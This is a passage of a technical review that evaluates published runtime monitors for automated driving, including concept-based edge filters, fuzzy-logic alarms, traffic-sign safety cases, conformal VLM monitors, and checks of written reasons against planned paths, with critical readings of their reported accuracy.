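The filter is an edge detector based on a theory of how materials reflect light. Roughly, it divides the difference in brightness across an edge by the average brightness around it. If a jacket has a brightness of 80 and the wall behind it 40, the result is 40/60 ≈ 0.67. When a cloud halves both values, the result is still 20/30 ≈ 0.67. Training adjusts the filter's width, which balances fine detail against resistance to noise.

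Keser and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on Broden, an image collection with labels for object parts. With the filter, it was 90% to 95% accurate on each of the ten concepts, at most 1.4 percentage points below a plain model without the filter. They then damaged the test images in nine ways, at the third of five severity levels. The table shows the share of people and cars that each model classified correctly under some of these conditions.

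| Test images | People, plain | People, with filter | Cars, plain | Cars, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Changed brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Compression | 35.1% | 83.8% | 69.7% | 87.6% |
| Image noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

The filter helps a great deal, though less against snow and noise, which add false edges. But the plain model may be a weak baseline. Its accuracy on people was between 33% and 35% for all nine kinds of damage, which suggests a general failure, such as giving the same answer for most damaged images. A plain model trained on some damaged images might have done much better. The test also measured only class accuracy, so it is unclear whether the scores for "head" or "wheel" stayed accurate.

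### What the alarms caught

Keser and colleagues tested the alarms on two object detectors. They ran YOLOv5 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where the monitor had to find invented objects, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object of the reported class. They also ran SqueezeDet on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, where the monitor had to find all false detections, including boxes that contain part of a real object but fit it badly.

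| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people, COCO | 20% | 4% |
| Invented cars, COCO | 26% | 12% |
| False pedestrians, KITTI | 83% | 1% |
| False pedestrians, KITTI, after fine-tuning | 72% | 95% |
| False cars, KITTI | 96% | 7% |
| False cars, KITTI, after fine-tuning | 81% | 56% |

Labelling errors partly explain the low recall on COCO. The researchers examined more than 50 cases where the monitor had missed an apparently invented object, and most involved missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels. In many of these cases, YOLOv5 may have detected a real, unlabelled person, in which case the monitor was correct not to flag the detection. But even if nine in ten of the missed cases were labelling mistakes, recall for people would rise from 4% to only about 29%.

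To fine-tune the monitor, the researchers ran SqueezeDet on about 3,700 training images, labeled each of the resulting boxes as false or correct, and trained the monitor on these examples. Recall for false pedestrians rose from 1% to 95%. The number of false alarms depends on how often SqueezeDet is wrong, which the paper does not report. If half of its pedestrian boxes were false, a precision of 72% would mean that 37% of the correct boxes triggered an alarm. If a tenth were false, about 4% would.

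The paper also reports no concept accuracy after fine-tuning, so the scores may no longer measure the parts they are named after. The new labels marked whether a box was false, not which parts it showed, and this kind of training makes leakage more likely. Badly fitting boxes add to the doubt, because a box shifted sideways can still show all five body parts, and accurate part scores would then give no reason to reject it. The monitor may have caught such boxes by using something other than the presence of parts. Retesting the fine-tuned model on Broden's part labels would have been an easy way to check.

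Fine-tuning also makes the monitor less independent of the detector, and that independence was a reason to use a separate monitor. A monitor trained on SqueezeDet's errors may need retraining when engineers replace SqueezeDet.

### Pedestrians the detector misses

Keser and colleagues left missed objects to future work. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) had already addressed them in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, starting from the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. Small concept models use the object detector's own activations to score every position in the image for body parts, and the monitor checks whether the detector has reported a person nearby.

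The rule uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one version, the truth of "if $a$, then $b$" is

$$\min(1,\; 1 - a + b)$$

If the score for "arm" at some position is 0.9 and the highest score for a person nearby is 0.2, the rule's truth value is 0.3 and the monitor's alarm score is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. An operator can see where in the image the unexplained arm is. Schwalbe and colleagues report that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. However, if the object detector's activations contain no trace of the pedestrian, they probably contain no trace of the arm either. A separately trained body-part detector, like the one Schwaiger and colleagues used, does not depend on those activations.

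The black-box monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) also looks for missed objects. It is a small network trained to predict, from activations at four stages of the object detector, whether the detector has missed at least one object in the image. On KITTI, its AUROC was 0.91 for one detector and 0.84 for another, compared with 0.85 and 0.74 for a monitor based on softmax confidence. With the second detector, it caught 80% of the images with a missed object, at a precision of about 62%. On a more varied set of driving images, its AUROC fell to 0.80 and 0.72.

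These figures are not directly comparable with the body-part monitor's because the errors are different. But an alarm from this black-box monitor gives an operator little useful information, because it does not identify what the detector missed or where. The network's attention weights show which of the four stages mattered most. That might help an engineer, but not someone who has to find a pedestrian in the image.

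### Concepts in a safety case

Before a car goes on the road, its maker needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Neural networks make this difficult because nobody can fully specify what "roadwork sign" means in pixels. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu et al., 2024) uses human-interpretable concepts to address this problem.

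Their example is a system that hands control to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign. The requirement "roadwork signs shall be detected" becomes a requirement that the model find four concepts in a large enough share of roadwork signs: the white background, the red border, the triangular shape and the construction-site symbol. The argument then has several steps, each with its own evidence.

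| Step | What must be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign to concepts | No other sign has the same concepts | Comparison of the concept lists of all 43 signs |
| Image to concept scores | The model finds each concept | Recall for each concept on roadwork signs |
| Concept scores to label | Right concepts lead to the right label | Count of images where concepts and label disagree |
| Operation | Rules catch the remaining errors | Share of errors caught and of correct answers rejected |

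The model has 43 concepts, including colours, shapes, digits and symbols, and rounds every score to 0 or 1 to limit leakage. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, it averaged 97.3% accuracy over 50 training runs, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. Its recall was also about two percentage points lower on roadwork signs, which matter most here.

To examine the step from concept scores to labels, Costa de Araujo and colleagues sorted 12,630 test images by whether all the concepts were right and whether the label was right. Both were right for 12,288 images and both wrong for 285. No image had the right concepts and the wrong label, as expected when every sign has its own combination of concepts. The remaining 57 images had the right label but at least one wrong concept. For example, the model recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit but reported a red border that was not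 there, so an operator would have read a false explanation for the label.

There is less evidence that the model detects individual concepts correctly. The paper sets requirements for recall on each roadwork concept but does not report the results. Even good recall might not show that the model detects each concept separately, because every roadwork sign in the data has the same four concepts. The model could recognise the whole sign and infer the red border, as the bird models may have inferred leg colour. Images with a covered border or a missing symbol would be a better test. Costa de Araujo and colleagues name correlated concepts as a threat to their argument.

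For use during operation, the paper proposes rules that every set of concepts must satisfy: exactly one main colour, exactly one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three digits and three symbols. The paper does not report how many errors these rules catch, but it shows three misclassified signs. The rules flag a priority-road sign in which the model found neither a main colour nor a shape. They would miss a snow warning that the model classified as a "keep right" sign, because a round blue sign with an arrow satisfies every rule.

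They would also miss the most dangerous of the three errors, a roadwork sign that the model misclassified as a "yield" sign. The model detected every concept except the construction-site symbol, and the remaining concepts correctly describe a yield sign. The paper proposes counting wrong concepts as a measure of severity, but this would also rank the error lowest, because it has one wrong concept while the snow warning has seven.

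Traffic signs are among the easiest objects in driving to describe with human-interpretable concepts, because an official design defines each one. Costa de Araujo and colleagues say pedestrians would be much harder to describe this way.

### Explaining errors by the conditions

A monitor can describe the conditions in which the object detector tends to fail, rather than the object itself. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) record the weather, road type, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and clarity. Their method groups similar conditions and learns a fuzzy rule for each group to predict whether the detector will miss something. Each group has a typical example, so an engineer can see a picture of the conditions its rule describes.

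The method learned ten groups from about 6,100 driving images and marked two as unreliable. One covered very dark images of city streets on clear nights. The other covered daytime images of city streets under overcast skies, with certain values for brightness, contrast and clarity. Salvi and colleagues then wrote a specification that allows the object detector to operate in most conditions but excludes these two.

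The specification is easy to read but hard to apply. It excludes the dark street by giving single values, such as a brightness of 18.167, without stating how close an image must be to them. A driver would also not recognise an overcast day as a hazard.

The accompanying safety case multiplies three numbers for each image: a 23% chance that the object detector misses something relevant, a 0.22% chance that a stopped car is ahead, and a 100% chance that a miss leads to a crash. The result is about 0.05%, which at ten images a second would mean a crash every three or four minutes. The 100% figure is deliberately pessimistic, because a tracking system continues to track a car through several missed images. But an assessor would not accept a bound this loose as evidence that the car is safe.

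Salvi and colleagues also ran the rules as a runtime monitor on images that met the specification. The table shows some of the monitors they compared, with each figure as a share of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
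| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy rules had the smallest safety gain, although the paper's abstract claims a better increase in safety than other monitors. They caught about 4% of the errors, and only a little over half of their alarms were real. Their advantage is that they rarely interrupt the car. For hazardous misses, meaning a missed car directly ahead, the safety gain was zero, and false alarms affected 3.2% of images.

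Salvi and colleagues argue that the gain is small because the specification already excludes the bad conditions. But the object detector missed something in about 41% of the remaining images, so there were still many errors to catch. More likely, the gain is small because most errors depend on the particular object, such as a distant car half hidden by a van. Two images taken a second apart share the same weather and street, but the object detector may fail on only one of them.

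### A bound on missed collisions

Monitors from 2026 increasingly use large VLMs to assess the whole scene or the car's planned path. A VLM might detect the risk that a child near the kerb could step out, which a list of body parts can't capture. But its assessments can be poor. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, drew planned paths onto camera images from a driving simulator and asked two VLMs whether each path was safe. Of the paths that led to a collision, Qwen3-VL flagged 4.6% as unsafe and Cosmos-Reason2 flagged 39.1%.

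Their monitor, published in October, adds a threshold that should limit missed collisions to 10%. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose 19 past paths led to a collision, and the monitor gave each a probability of being unsafe. The threshold is the second-lowest of these 19 probabilities. If a new collision path comes from the same source, its probability is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the threshold and triggering an alarm. But if the threshold is only 0.04, many safe paths will trigger alarms too.

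The monitor computes these probabilities with a linear probe on the VLM's activations instead of using the VLM's answer. The probe separated safe from unsafe paths much better. The monitor also gives more weight to past cases from similar scenes. Each cell shows the share of collision paths flagged, then the share of safe paths flagged.

| Monitor | Qwen3-VL | Cosmos-Reason2 |
|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6% / 0.3% | 39.1% / 1.9% |
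| Calibrated, all past cases weighted equally | 77.5% / 27.7% | 80.5% / 30.4% |
| Calibrated, similar scenes weighted more | 89.6% / 51.8% | 88.4% / 44.5% |

The full monitor comes close to the 90% target, but it flags about half of all safe paths. If 1% of a car's planned paths were unsafe, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real.

The guarantee can fail in practice. The version in the middle row should also have reached 90% in theory, but it fell short by about ten percentage points or more. The theory assumes that past and new cases are interchangeable. Here, the new cases came from different scenarios, and neighbouring video frames resemble each other, as Marques and colleagues acknowledge. So although the full monitor did better in this test, the theory does not ensure that result.

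The monitor also raises alarms without an explanation. It contains a model that can generate text, but its decision depends on a number computed from activations, so in this sense it is a black-box monitor.

### Expected and actual actions

A monitor can use a VLM to interpret the scene and still decide using named categories. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) show a VLM a short video that ends before the car reacts. The VLM reasons in free text about what a good driver would do, then chooses "continue", "slow", "stop" or "wait". The monitor uses a fixed rule to compare this choice with the car's actual motion. For example, if the VLM chose "stop", the car must have stopped or waited.

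In one video, a highway billboard shows a stop sign. The VLM identifies the sign as only a picture and selects "continue". The car instead brakes from about 45 miles per hour to a standstill, so the monitor raises an alarm. An object detector that reports a stop sign here has recognised the shape correctly, and a check for a red border and an octagonal shape would confirm the detection.

The test, published in November, used 235 generated videos, 110 of which showed the car acting wrongly. The table compares the two-step monitor with a single step in which the same VLM evaluates the whole video directly.

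| | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Wrong actions caught | 77.3% | 53.6% |
| Correct actions flagged | 12.0% | 7.2% |

The monitor is much better at catching needless reactions than ignored hazards. In a closely related version of the test, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. When the VLM's expectation was acceptable, the monitor correctly compared it with the car's motion in 180 of 181 cases, so the weak point seems to be working out what the scene requires.

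The fixed rule treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so it would fail to raise an alarm if a car slowed sharply for a picture of brake lights but did not stop.

Adejumo and colleagues chose the wording of one important instruction from more than 30 versions using the same 235 videos, which probably makes the results look better than they should. They caution that the two-step monitor receives motion data that the one-step version lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of stating an expectation. The monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per video. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 650 metres in that time, so for now the method is suited to reviewing recordings.

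### Checking a plan against its stated reason

Some driving models now output a written reason for each planned path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for instance, might output "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", followed by its path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests whether a monitor can catch errors by comparing the reason with the path.

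They first judged 150 of the written reasons by hand and found 50 unreliable. Of those, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. Reasons for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The planned path did not follow 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, so the model gave a reliable reason and acted on it in only 74 of the 150 plans.

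Yu and colleagues then built three monitors to find the 26 mismatches. The first translates the reason and the path into actions from a fixed list, using about 200 phrases and some thresholds on speed and curvature, and checks whether the actions match. The other two use an AI model as a judge to score how well the path fits the reason. One gives the judge only the path's coordinates, while the other also gives it the path's position relative to the lane.

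| Monitor | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 0.38 |
| Judge with coordinates | 0.56–0.62 |
| Judge with coordinates and lane position | 0.65–0.82 |

The trash-bin example shows why the lane matters. Relative to the lane, the planned path took the car from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matches the nudge to the left given in the reason. Because the road bent to the right, the same path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, and would seem to contradict the reason if measured from that heading.

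A mismatch is a warning sign but not proof of danger, since 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. When given the lane position, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths with every judge, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones, depending on the judge. Two simpler kinds of safety monitor, which ignored the stated reason, caught at most four of the nine. The other two unsafe paths matched their stated reasons, so even a perfect comparison of path and reason would have missed them.

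The test covered only plans whose reasons people had already judged reliable. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set came with unreliable reasons, and a car has no person on board to filter these out. A monitor might report that a path follows an instruction to keep behind a vehicle that isn't there.

Two judges that wrote out their reasoning took a median of about 4 and 30 seconds, while one that only returned probabilities took 0.1 seconds, close to the interval between Alpamayo's new plans. For one judge, requiring two mismatches in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% but cut recall from 88% to 60%.

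### Free text or fixed concepts

A free-text reason can describe things that engineers may not have put on a list of concepts, such as a stop sign on a billboard or a trash bin in the lane. It is also easy to check in a single case, since someone who reads "slow down because the light is red" can look at the light. In such cases, free text is at least as easy to check as a score of 0.1 for the concept "head".

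Free-text reasons are harder to check in bulk than fixed concepts. An engineer can measure a fixed concept's error rate by comparing its scores with labels on thousands of images, as Keser and colleagues did before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues had to read each reason and judge whether it was reliable, and on a set of hazardous scenes, a second annotator agreed with the first in only 13 of 19 cases. An error rate measured on one model's reasons may also be a poor estimate for the next model, which will write different ones.

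A model's fluent reasons can also hide problems with its camera images. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and lighting changes to the images given to an earlier Alpamayo model. The model kept making claims such as "the lane ahead is clear" with the same confidence. A concept score could at least move towards 0.5 as the image got worse, although detectors can also be confidently wrong.

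Changes in the text were more informative than its tone. When the damage changed the written reason, the planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average, and by 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. (These distances combine the differences at all 64 points on the path, so they correspond to gaps of roughly 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point.) As an alarm for large changes in the path, a changed reason had 83% precision and 65% recall. However, the test compared each damaged image with its clean original, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons for successive images instead, but have not tested this.

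They also stress that the link between the written reason and the path is a correlation, so the reason may not produce the path. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the written reasoning changed Alpamayo 1.5's actions but did not change those of another driving model. Anyone who wants to treat a written reason as an explanation would have to repeat that experiment for each model, just as they would have to test whether a named concept affects a network's answer.

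Fixed categories can make part of a free-text reason easier to check, but how well this works depends on which component assigns the category. Yu and colleagues' phrase list did badly because it had to interpret whatever the driving model wrote. Adejumo and colleagues' VLM chooses one of four actions itself, and the comparison then almost never fails. A simple rule can then check the conclusion, but the claim behind it, that the stop sign is only a picture on a billboard, is still free text, and no part of the monitor verifies it.
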